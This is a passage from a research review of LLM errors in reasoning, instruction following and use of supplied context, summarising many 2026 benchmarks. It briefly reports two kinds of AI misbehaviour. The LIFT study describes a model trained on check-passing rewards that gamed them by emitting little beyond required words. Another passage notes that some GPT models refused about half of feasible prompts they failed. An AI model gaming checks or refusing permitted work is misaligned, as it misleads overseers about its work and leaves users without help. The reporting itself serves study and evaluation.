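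Quantization reduced accuracy by at most 3.1 percentage points, but it changed the mix of errors. In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the share of wrong answers labelled Shortcut Collapse rose from 44% to 78% when the weights were stored in four bits. Hollow Convergence became less common in two of the models, falling from 32.0% to 19.2% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 29.9% to 13.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's conclusion mistakenly describes this as an increase.

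A response can count as Hollow Convergence without containing a false step. In one published example, the model answers "What is 15% of 240?" with 36 and shows no calculation. Two people labelled 300 of the responses and agreed on 279. All 21 disagreements were about whether a right answer came with enough reasoning. The rates therefore include many responses that were brief rather than illogical.

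The labels for wrong answers are even less reliable. When a second model labelled a sample of 600 responses, its labels matched the first model's in 80.6% of the Shortcut Collapse cases but in none of the Confidence Snowballing cases. Two of the four answers the paper presents as wrong are correct. One states that a car travelling at 60 miles per hour for 2.5 hours covers 150 miles. The other gives 48 as the total when Sam has 12 marbles and John has three times as many.

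Asking for a proof instead of an answer makes faulty reasoning easier to detect. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs in a simple formal language. A program checked every step, ignored minor slips in notation and reported the first substantive error.

Models with similar scores on final answers can differ greatly in their ability to produce a valid argument. On MATH 500, which scores final answers, GPT-4.1 got 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On one of the proof-writing tasks, they got 35%, 94% and 49% respectively. Writing a formal proof is a different task, so the gap does not show that GPT-4.1 reasoned badly in most of its correct MATH 500 answers.

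Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often made an invalid inference in a proof but rejected the same inference when asked about it separately.

### Rules with nested exceptions

Laws and insurance policies often contain exceptions to exceptions, in the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested whether models could apply such rules. One set of 68 cases used an invented law on who may crew a spacecraft, which includes these provisions:

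- Crew members need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- People aged 60 or over are exempt from that requirement.
- The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is always exempt.

If A means having the hours and the licence, B being 60 or over, C going on an orbital mission and D having 1,000 hours, a person satisfies this part of the law when

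A or (B and not C) or D.

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence fails A and B but meets D, so they qualify. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 gave the right answer each time. Simpson and colleagues conclude that most of the models treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age.

Opus 4.6 failed seven of the 68 cases, each time rejecting someone who qualified. The researchers ran each of those seven cases ten times and the model was wrong every time, so the errors were not random. They then tried a prompt that warned the model about exceptions and told it to consider each exemption separately. With this prompt, the model wrongly rejected four people instead of seven, but it wrongly accepted 20, and its score fell from 61 to 44.

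When Simpson and colleagues repeated the tests in April with the original prompt, several of the results had changed:

| Cases | Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft crew | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Spacecraft crew | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| Construction insurance | GPT-5.4 | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |

The April insurance test included 16 new cases. The changes for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were only two cases each and could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the improvement in Opus 4.6, which had failed 70 times in a row in March. Simpson and colleagues attribute the changes to updates that the developers made without changing the models' names, though they had no direct evidence of an update.

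They also withdrew an earlier finding that GPT-5.4, when set to think briefly, got only seven of 11 insurance cases right. A new run with the same setting got all 11 right, and none of their saved code could reproduce the original result. They had to raise GPT-5.3's score from three to seven out of 11 because their test software had cut off some responses before the answer appeared and counted them as wrong.

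Because the strongest models were now getting nearly everything right, the researchers wrote 20 harder insurance cases. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right when set to think briefly and 19 at its default setting, where it did no extended thinking. Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 got 18. Twenty cases are too few to rank the models, but GPT-5.4 at its default setting and both Claude models made the same mistake on one case. They accepted a claim because a later clause seemed to cover it, although the claim had already failed under an earlier one.

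Simpson and colleagues work on a competing product, a program that applies rules once someone has translated them into formal logic. The program got every case right, but the formal rules it ran also defined the correct answers. Simpson and colleagues also wrote some of the spacecraft cases after seeing which cases models failed. The study is good evidence that leading models could consistently misapply nested exceptions in early 2026, but it does not show how often they do so with real laws or whether newer models still do.

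### Progress on proofs in 2026

Mathematical proofs show most clearly how reasoning has improved, because graders check the argument as well as the result. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), human experts graded several reasoning models' solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. No model scored more than 30%, and most scored below 5%.

A year later, GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% on the 2026 problems in an evaluation by the MathArena project, according to Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026*. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.0%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) explains that three models graded the proofs before the MathArena team reviewed every solution by hand. The problems change each year, but a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain such a large rise. GPT-5.4's one significant failure was to use an invalid counterexample to argue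 that a true statement was false.

Stronger models soon did better on a harder contest. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in which a proof earned seven points if it was complete and none if any essential step was unproved. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. Less capable models made 18 attempts at Problem 3, and all of them failed.

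Results on research mathematics were more mixed. In 2026, a project called First Proof tested four publicly available AI systems on ten problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that at least one system gave an essentially correct answer to six or seven of them. The systems also produced a great deal of faulty work, which paid experts had to grade, according to the magazine.

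As models improve, their remaining errors can become harder to detect. A system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models officially entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 30 out of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that the system used a model to check its proofs during the contest, and that a separate panel of models graded them afterwards. The checking model and the panel both accepted the proofs of Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each only one point.

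## Instruction-following failures

GPT-4 broke at least one of the prompt's requirements in 57% of ReaLMistake's maths tasks. Researchers call such requirements constraints. Suppose a user asks for an announcement of a new jacket that has at most 80 words, uses "waterproof" twice and suits retired hillwalkers. A short program can count the words and look for "waterproof", but a person or an LLM has to judge whether the text suits retired hillwalkers.

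*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests both sorts of constraint and gives an example of a failure on each. In one task, the user asked for a poem in which the last word of each sentence became the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so the checking program rejected the poem. In another task, the model had to play a social media adviser whose knowledge ended in early 2023, and to admit this when asked about later trends. When the user asked what was popular in June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro presented its advice as up to date, and two LLM judges decided that it had not met the requirement.

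A program gives the same result every time, but it checks only whether a response meets the literal wording of a requirement. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports that 82.4% of the responses that passed a requirement to include code blocks had left the blocks empty. Training a model to pass such checks can make this problem worse. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a dataset that rewarded it for passing checks of this kind. After 180 training steps, its reward had reached the maximum, but its median response had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. Some responses contained little except the required words. The same model kept writing normal responses when the reward also depended on covering the requested content.

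### Passing a constraint and passing a task

A user who sets three constraints usually wants all three met. Xu and colleagues therefore score a response *r* to a conversation *x* by multiplying the verdicts on its *k* constraints:

pass(*x*, *r*) = *v*₁(*x*, *r*) × *v*₂(*x*, *r*) × … × *v*ₖ(*x*, *r*).

Each verdict *v* is 1 if the response meets that constraint and 0 if it doesn't, so one unmet constraint makes the product 0. The task-level pass rate is the fraction of tasks with a product of 1. The constraint-level pass rate is the fraction of all constraints that the model meets.

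Constraint-level and task-level pass rates can differ widely. Suppose a model answers four tasks with three constraints each and breaks three of the twelve constraints. Its constraint-level pass rate is 75%. If the three failures fall in different responses, only one task passes, so the task-level rate is 25%. If they all fall in one response, three tasks pass, so the task-level rate is also 75%.

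### Building tasks that a model can solve

A benchmark with many constraints may ask for the impossible, in which case failures reveal nothing about the model. ComplexIF deals with this by keeping only tasks that a strong model has solved. Xu and colleagues built the program-checked part in five steps:

1. An LLM took real requests from three existing datasets and removed any requirements about format, leaving only the topic.
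2. Another LLM, playing the user, planned a conversation of four to ten user turns about the topic. It asked only for content, so that its messages would not contradict a constraint added later.
3. The researchers drew one to three constraints from IFBench, an earlier benchmark, and an LLM worked them into the user's messages. The first always went into the opening message and any others into later ones. A program discarded the task if the rewording had lost a number or a quoted phrase.
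4. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 played the assistant, and the simulated user adapted its messages to the replies.
5. The same model wrote up to eight final responses. The task survived only if at least one of them met every constraint.

This left 2,243 tasks. Most had a single constraint and a few constraint types dominated, so Xu and colleagues selected a more balanced set of 1,245. The second part of the benchmark has 1,471 tasks with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no questions about the response. A typical rubric has six questions, and LLM judges answer most of them. In both parts, the tested model receives the conversation up to the last user message and writes only the final response.

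Xu and colleagues tested 14 models. None satisfied every constraint on even half of the program-checked tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The table gives task-level pass rates for four of the models and the average of all 14:

| Model | One constraint | Two | Three | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (highest) | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 31.5% |
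| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6% | 23.9% | 13.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 32B (lowest) | 16.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 11.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% | 25.1% |

Some responses were empty, often those from commercial models, and these count as failures in the table. Xu and colleagues also calculated average pass rates for the 1,168 tasks that nearly all the models had answered, which were 33.5% with one constraint, 21.7% with two and 13.7% with three.

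On the rubric tasks, models met 90.6% of the individual requirements. Each task had 6.8 requirements on average, so occasional misses lowered task-level pass rates to between 53.0% and 76.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on these tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led on program-checked constraints, ranked second.

Scores on single constraints are low partly because IFBench's constraints are deliberately unusual. Few users, for example, ask for a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the models never managed this in 369 attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in four of 31.

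The rankings also mix settings, since the commercial models could think before answering but most of the open models could not. When Xu and colleagues turned thinking on for Qwen3.5 27B, its pass rate rose from 22.3% to 37.6%, which is higher than Claude Opus 4.6's. The two Qwen models tested both ways wrote about 700 tokens per response without thinking and more than 5,000 with it. All 14 models are older than the best now available, so current systems may score higher than 48.4%.

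### Whether constraints fail independently

If a model meets each constraint with probability *q*, and meeting one doesn't change its chance of meeting another, it should pass a task with *k* constraints with probability *q*ᵏ. The same multiplication applies to long chains of reasoning steps. With *q* at 50%, the model would pass 25% of tasks with two constraints and 12.5% with three. Xu and colleagues found that every model did better than this formula predicts, by an average of 3.0 percentage points with two constraints and 6.0 with three.

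The size of the gap depends on how one measures *q*. It could be the model's pass rate on tasks with only one constraint, or its constraint-level pass rate on the same two- or three-constraint tasks that the formula is meant to predict. For Claude Opus 4.6, the two methods give these results:

| | Two constraints | Three constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from one-constraint tasks (*q* = 40.7%) | 16.6% | 6.7% |
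| Predicted from the same tasks (*q* = 46.9% and 42.3%) | 22.0% | 7.6% |
| Actual pass rate | 27.6% | 15.3% |

Xu and colleagues describe *q* only as the fraction of single constraints that a model satisfies, but the gaps they report roughly match those from the second method. The first method would give gaps of about eight points in both cases. The second method is also fairer, because one-constraint tasks contain a different mix of constraints.

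Models beat the prediction because their failures cluster in the same tasks. If a model has an 80% chance of meeting each constraint in the easy half of tasks and a 20% chance in the hard half, its average *q* is 50%, so the formula predicts that it will pass 25% of two-constraint tasks. But it would pass 64% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones, or 34% overall. Xu and colleagues explain their results this way, and their tasks did vary greatly in difficulty. Of the 1,168 tasks, 36% were solved by none of the 14 models and 3.9% by all of them.

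The filter may hide some of the difficulty that added constraints create. The average constraint-level pass rate was 33.4% with one constraint and 40.1% with two, although one would expect each constraint to be harder to meet when others compete with it. A two-constraint task stayed in the benchmark only if a strong model had met both constraints in one response, which probably removed many of the hardest two-constraint tasks.

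Vasileva tested longer lists without such a filter. The study gave 15 models prompts with 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types that a program can check, and rejected only combinations that were logically impossible. Here each constraint did become harder to meet as the list grew. The average constraint-level pass rate closely followed the curve

rate(*k*) = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹,

which means that each added constraint reduced the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the curve to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for 9 to 12 with an average error of only 0.2 percentage points.

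When prompts had eight constraints, models met 40.7% of the constraints on average but met all eight in only 5.7% of responses. GPT-5.5, the best model in the study, succeeded on more than half of the prompts until they had seven constraints. Twelve of the 15 models fell below a 50% success rate when prompts had three constraints or fewer.

Part of this decline may come from limits on response length. Claude 4.7 Opus moved up from tenth to second place when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, because its thinking had been using up tokens it needed for the answer.

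Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent. Across 601 pairs of constraints, the average correlation between failing one and failing the other was 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together. Most exceptions were pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an acrostic needs one sentence for each letter, so a response with the wrong number of sentences may fail both the acrostic and a separate sentence-count requirement. That pair had a correlation of 0.501.

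Even weak correlations between failures have a large combined effect over eight constraints. If failures were independent, each model's joint success rate would be its constraint-level rate raised to the eighth power. The average across models would then be about 1.5%, well below the actual 5.7%. Refusals may explain some of the clustering of failures, because a refusal breaks most constraints at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused to attempt about half of the possible prompts that they failed.

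The study also compares models' actual pass rates with a prediction that assumes failures are independent and so multiplies the pass rates for individual constraints. Models beat the prediction by 26 points with one constraint and by about one point with twelve. With one constraint there is nothing to multiply, so the prediction should equal the actual rate. A 26-point gap can arise only if the prediction uses pass rates pooled over prompts with any number of constraints. The shrinking gap is therefore poor evidence about whether failures are independent.

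Repeated attempts give better evidence that some prompts are hard for a given model. Vasileva gave each of three models five attempts at every prompt and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. If attempts failed independently, the largest rises in success rate should have been 51 to 54 percentage points. They were only 22 to 24 points, although the five responses almost always differed in wording.

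### Early, late and distant constraints

Xu and colleagues found no sign that models forget early constraints in conversations of four to ten user turns. Models met constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final response, and longer conversations did not lower the pass rate.

In the benchmark paper *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Purpura, Wang and colleagues found that a constraint's position in a list affected how well models followed it. They asked seven models to write short business texts, such as marketing emails, with up to 20 listed constraints. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were better at following constraints near the start of the list, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were better with those near the end.

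| Study | Where the constraints appear | Number of constraints | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Spread over a conversation | 1–3 | None found |
| Vasileva | Together in one prompt, in random order | 1–12 | Negligible |
| Purpura and colleagues | In one list, in varied order | 1–20 | Differs by model |

Putting all the constraints in one prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because Vasileva also did this and found almost no effect. However, the January study used longer lists and older, mostly smaller models. Its scoring was also more lenient, since a response judged at least half compliant passed.

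The way Purpura and colleagues measured position may also explain some of the difference. Their score for a position covers every prompt with a constraint there, so the score for first place includes lists of all lengths, while the score for twentieth place includes only lists of 20. Nearly all the models did worse on lists of more than 15, so lower scores at late positions could partly be an effect of length. Length would not explain why three models did better at late positions. Two of those, Claude and Gemini, did very well on the nineteenth constraint and much worse on the twentieth. A real effect of position seems unlikely to reverse so suddenly, and only about 200 prompts had a twentieth constraint.

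In Xu and colleagues' study, the first constraint always appears in the opening message, so its distance from the final response equals the length of the conversation, and the design cannot fully separate the two. They also note that accuracy on another benchmark, SEQUOR, fell over the course of 50-turn conversations. The absence of a position effect may hold only for fairly short conversations and lists.

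Constraints can also apply to different parts of a response. In LIFT, a model drafts a document from an outline, and most constraints apply to one section, such as "write this section in German". This let Goldstein and colleagues keep the number of constraints on a section fixed while adding more to the rest of the document. Each step up in the density of constraints elsewhere lowered the section's score by 0.4% for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8, 0.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.5% for GPT-5.5, but by 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. So strong models can handle many constraints in one document with little interference between sections.

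Most models scored lower when every constraint applied to the whole document, even though these tasks had far fewer constraints. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on documents with separate sections and 0.71 on those without. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.88 and 0.65. GPT-5 nano was an exception, scoring 0.59 and 0.71. Some of the low scores might reflect impossible tasks, because LIFT has no filter like ComplexIF's and does not check whether different types of constraint contradict each other.

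### When constraints damage the reasoning

Constraints can also cause a model to get the underlying task wrong. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this with constraints that should have made no difference, because the model's earlier correct answer already met them. Suppose a model correctly solves the problem about ticket sales in four sentences and uses the word "therefore". The researchers would give it the problem again and ask for four sentences that include "therefore".

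Qi and colleagues started with problems that a model had solved and added five constraints taken from its own answer. These covered the method, length, style, keywords and structure. Their measure, SustainScore, is the percentage of the problems that the model still solves:

| Model | Maths | Questions that combine several facts | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
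| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.3% | 73.9% | 78.1% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% |

Some of the loss would occur even without the constraints, because any change to a prompt can turn a right answer into a wrong one, especially if the model only just managed to solve the problem. As a control, Qi and colleagues gave six models longer paraphrases of the maths problems with no added constraints. The models still solved 92.6% to 97.9% of them, compared with 86.5% to 91.3% when constraints were added. The difference for each model, about three to eight percentage points, is the extra loss from constraints. They ran this control only for maths, so it is unclear how much of the larger losses in code would remain after a similar correction.

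Models usually followed the added constraints. In a separate maths test with 1 to 16 required keywords, eight models met more than 94% of the keyword requirements on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Most of the loss in accuracy appeared within the first five keywords, and a benchmark that checked only for the keywords would not have detected it.

Qi and colleagues examined 50 failures and found two main patterns. In some, the model reasoned incorrectly. In others, it found the right solution but gave it in the wrong form, for example without the required units. An answer in the wrong form is an instruction-following failure if the prompt specified the form. If it didn't, the failure may only reflect a limitation of automatic marking. Models that answered directly made more reasoning errors, while models that reasoned at length more often gave the right solution in the wrong form.

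The researchers also looked at attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. In seven models, attention to the constraints was higher in failed responses than in successful ones, especially towards the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to constraints interferes with reasoning. The cause could also run the other way, with attention to the instructions increasing because the response is already going wrong.

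### The constraints that fail most often

Models are better at including or avoiding a word than at controlling the length and arrangement of a whole text. In Vasileva's study, they avoided a forbidden word 89.7% of the time and included the required words 80.1% of the time, but correctly stated the length of their own text only 13% of the time. As lists grew longer, performance on structural constraints, such as the number of sentences or paragraphs, also fell twice as fast as performance on word constraints.

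Mao and Chen (2026), in *IFHierBench*, tested 35 types of constraint on seven models. These five had the lowest pass rates:

| Constraint | All seven models | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of characters | 53.5% | 90.1% |
| Exact number of words | 67.3% | 96.7% |
| First word of a particular paragraph | 73.2% | 97.8% |
| Value from a fixed list of options | 75.6% | 82.4% |
| Exact number of sentences | 81.4% | 98.3% |

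Four of the five involve counting. Mao and Chen suggest that models get little practice with exact character counts because the IFEval benchmark, whose constraints developers also use in training, doesn't include them. Stronger models have largely overcome the problem, and GPT-5.5 did worse at choosing from a list of options than at counting.

Nesting caused much larger losses. A prompt in IFHierBench might ask for a data object with a headline and a list of three bullet points, then limit the headline to 60 characters and each bullet point to 15 words. GPT-5.5 met every constraint on 86.7% of prompts without nesting, but on only 49.3% with one level and 35.3% with three. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 78.7% to 22.7%. Prompts with more levels may also contain more constraints, so depth may not be the only cause.

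If a response lacks a required section, the checking program marks every constraint in that section as failed. The pass rates by type seem to exclude these cases. No type has a pass rate below 53.5%, but the seven models passed only 22% to 65% of all constraints, and five passed less than 40%. Many failures must therefore come from getting the overall structure wrong, which a ranking of individual constraint types does not show.

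### How much scores depend on the judge

Scores for tone, audience and other matters of judgement depend on the judge. Xu and colleagues had three models grade the same rubric responses. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient and passed 68.1% of tasks on average, compared with 64.3% for GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% for GPT-5.5. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 5.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were only 1.8 points apart, so a reader who compared scores from different judges could easily conclude that the newer model was worse.

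The judges ranked the 14 models in nearly the same order, but they often disagreed about individual requirements. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict on 94.5% of the items they judged. That sounds high, but about 90% of items pass under any judge, so two judges would agree on about 85% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) ≈ (0.945 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 0.63.

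A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The other two pairs of judges scored 0.57 and 0.53. Disagreements largely average out over thousands of items, so the rankings are stable, but a single verdict is much less reliable.

Another reason for some caution about Claude Opus 4.6's first place on the rubric tasks is that it wrote them, and a task passed the filter only if Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it. The filter therefore removed tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do and kept some that other models could not. Leniency towards its own work cannot explain the result, because it came first under all three judges.

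Agreement between judges also does not show that they are right. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge, Gemma 4 31B, with human annotators and found an F1 of only 0.73. Purpura and colleagues reported agreement of 0.82 and 0.83 between GPT-4o-mini and two human experts, who agreed with each other at 0.94.

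## Context errors, including memory overriding the supplied text

A response can meet every requirement on length and format and still misuse the text it should rest on. Suppose a user supplies this invented notice, which gives the wrong year for the opening of the Eiffel Tower:

> The Eiffel Tower exhibition runs from 3 May to 30 June. Entry costs £9, or £5 for students. The tower opened in 1887.

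The user asks for the exhibition's dates, all the ticket prices and the year the tower opened, and tells the model to use only the notice. The model can go wrong in four ways:

- It can contradict the notice, for example by stating that the exhibition ends on 30 July.
- It can leave out a relevant part, such as the student price.
- It can add something the notice does not support, such as a free guided tour.
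- It can answer from memory and give 1889 as the year the tower opened.

The tower did open in 1889, but as in the Northgate example, Kamoi and colleagues would count the remembered answer as a context error.

Omissions are harder to judge. An omission can sensibly count as an error only if the request called for the missing part, as the request here did by asking for all the prices. Kamoi and colleagues require that a response not ignore any part of the context, but taken literally, every short summary would break that rule.

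### Context errors in single steps

*GRACE* looked for such errors in each step of a model's reasoning. It tested ten models on questions supplied with the text needed to answer them. Some questions required facts from several Wikipedia passages, and others came from logic exams. A step counts as faithful if its claims are stated in the text or follow logically from it.

The team did not choose the types of error in advance. A model described in its own words what was wrong with more than 30,000 flawed steps, and software grouped similar descriptions into 138 clusters. The researchers then merged these by hand into eight categories, four for each kind of question:

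| Questions | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Groundedness violation | The text does not say where the film director Mario Bava died. The model infers Rome because the text mentions an embassy there. |
| Wikipedia | Contradiction | The text says the French won the Battle of Borodino. The model says the Russians did. |
| Wikipedia | Confusion | The text gives "hogeschool" as a Dutch term. The model also applies it to Finland, which has its own term. |
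| Wikipedia | Evidence neglect | The text says when a building went up. The model replies that the text doesn't say. |
| Logic exams | Reversed reasoning | The text says a group needs unity to have political influence. The model says it needs an inability to unite. |
| Logic exams | Wrong argument reading | The text describes an alliance against Napoleon. The model treats Napoleon as a member. |
| Logic exams | Rule violation | The text says Berto does not go to Canada. The model sends Berto there. |
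| Logic exams | Overreaching claim | The text says "almost all" genetic advances raise ethical dilemmas. The model says "every" advance does. |

Some unfaithful steps, such as changing "almost all" to "every", could count as reasoning errors under this report's four categories, so the rate of unfaithful steps covers more than context errors.

People labelled 2,044 steps from 437 responses. In the three open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters, an average of 23.8% of steps were unfaithful, compared with 43.7% in the five models with 7 to 14 billion. Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 30.8%, and GPT-4o mini, an older model, had the highest rate at 58.1%. Rates were also higher on the two sets of Wikipedia questions (44% and 49%) than on the two sets of exam questions (about 30%).

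The team chose responses on which three LLM judges had disagreed, so these rates are not typical of the models' responses in general. The selection could also distort the comparison by model size. If small models make more blatant errors, on which judges agree, the test set would leave out many of those errors.

A model can draw on memory in an otherwise careful answer. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, had to name the main airport in the city where a footballer's team was based. The supplied passages did not give the location of the club, IF Brommapojkarna, so the model added from memory that Bromma is a district of Stockholm. This is true and led to the right airport, but annotators labelled the step a groundedness violation because none of the passages supported it.

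### How researchers set text against memory

When the text and the model's memory agree, a correct answer does not show which of them the model used. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests this by pairing each question with two nearly identical contexts, only one of which contains the information needed. A model that relies on the text should answer when given that context and say "I don't know" when given the other. If it answers correctly both times, it may be using memory.

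Researchers can also supply a text that contradicts what the model has learned. Longpre and colleagues (2021) did this by replacing the correct name in a passage with another. An altered passage might credit Isaac Newton with discovering radium but still mention Paris and 1898. Xie and colleagues (2024) instead used fluent passages that supported the false answer throughout.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models ignored the passages with swapped names about 47% of the time but followed the fluent passages about 96% of the time. It attributes the difference to inconsistencies that swapping a name leaves in the passage, making it less believable. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it directly, and the two earlier studies also used different models.

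A third method uses events that happened after a model's training data ends. The model has no memory of these events for a false passage to contradict. Comparing its responses to false passages about these events and about older ones shows how much of its resistance to false text depends on memory.

All these methods create a conflict between context and memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists two other kinds of conflict. Supplied passages can contradict each other, or the model's own knowledge can be inconsistent, so that its answer changes with the wording of the question.

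### When models follow the text

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because they put models in three different situations, or "regimes". In the first, the model is given only a document and a question. In the second, it has already given its own answer before it sees the document. In the third, the prompt specifies which source to trust.

The study tested all three with 450 questions, many of them about who directed or wrote something. Each came with a false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". (Gus Trikonis directed the film.) Wikipedia page views served as a measure of how well known each subject was. The table shows how often five models gave the false answer:

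| Model | Saw only the false sentence | Answered first, obscure subject | Answered first, well-known subject | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

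The instruction about which source to trust had the largest effect. When instructed to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer almost every time. When instructed to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely gave it, although the document still contained the false sentence. Jeripity Venkata ran this part of the experiment on only 100 questions, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

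Models that had already answered were more likely to keep their answer if the subject was well known. In the statistical model fitted to Claude's results, ten times as many page views reduced the odds of switching to the false answer by about 60%. Gemini hardly resisted the false answer even on well-known subjects, but its low rate in the last column shows that it could resist when told to.

Answering first may not be why models resisted the false sentence. The prompt in that version also said that a "new source disagrees", which may have made them less likely to follow it. When a single message told GPT-5.5 what it had said earlier and then gave the false sentence without this warning, the model followed the sentence 98.2% of the time.

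The models also often didn't know the correct answer. Without a document, they answered between 39.6% and 62.0% of the questions correctly. But knowing the answer did little to prevent errors. In the single-message version, Claude gave the false answer to 93.2% of the questions it had answered correctly without a document.

### Asking the model to check the text

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, found that telling a model to check a passage before using it can make its answers worse. They used 3,629 questions about news events, 1,827 about events before the models' training data ended and 1,802 about later events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one passage supporting the true answer, one supporting a false answer and one that left the question open. Researchers can reuse the old questions and add newer events as models with more recent training data come out.

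Lai and Huang compared two main prompts. The ordinary prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if they conflicted. The checking prompt told it to verify that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from the passage or decline. This is how often models gave the false answer when the passage was false:

| Model | Earlier events, ordinary prompt | Earlier events, checking prompt | Later events, ordinary prompt | Later events, checking prompt |
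|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% | 60.9% |

With the ordinary prompt, every model tested on both periods resisted false passages better when they concerned earlier events, which it might remember. The checking prompt removed much of this advantage. Lai and Huang calculate the change from the number of questions on which a model switched to the false answer, *b*, the number on which it switched away, *c*, and the total, *N*. For o4-mini on earlier events, this gives

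change = 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *N* = 100 × (976 − 6) / 1,825 ≈ 53.2 percentage points.

The checking prompt asks for a check and also makes the passage the main source. Lai and Huang tried to separate the effects of these two instructions on 902 of the later questions. A prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check raised the rate of false answers to about 97% in all five models tested. The checking prompt had lower rates, so the harm seems to come from giving the passage priority. But the prompts also differed in other wording, so this comparison does not fully isolate the cause.

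The checking prompt also made models reject good evidence. On questions about earlier events, GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer. When o4-mini was given the same prompt and asked which caucus two members of the US Congress had tried to form in 2021, it declined to answer from a true passage about the "America First Caucus" but accepted a false one about the "Freedom First Caucus".

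Another prompt, which warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to put its own knowledge first, worked better. On earlier events, it restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had turned into false ones, and accuracy with true passages stayed within a percentage point of the ordinary prompt's. Its effect is limited when the model has no stored knowledge of the event. On the 902 questions about later events, o4-mini still gave the false answer 75.2% of the time.

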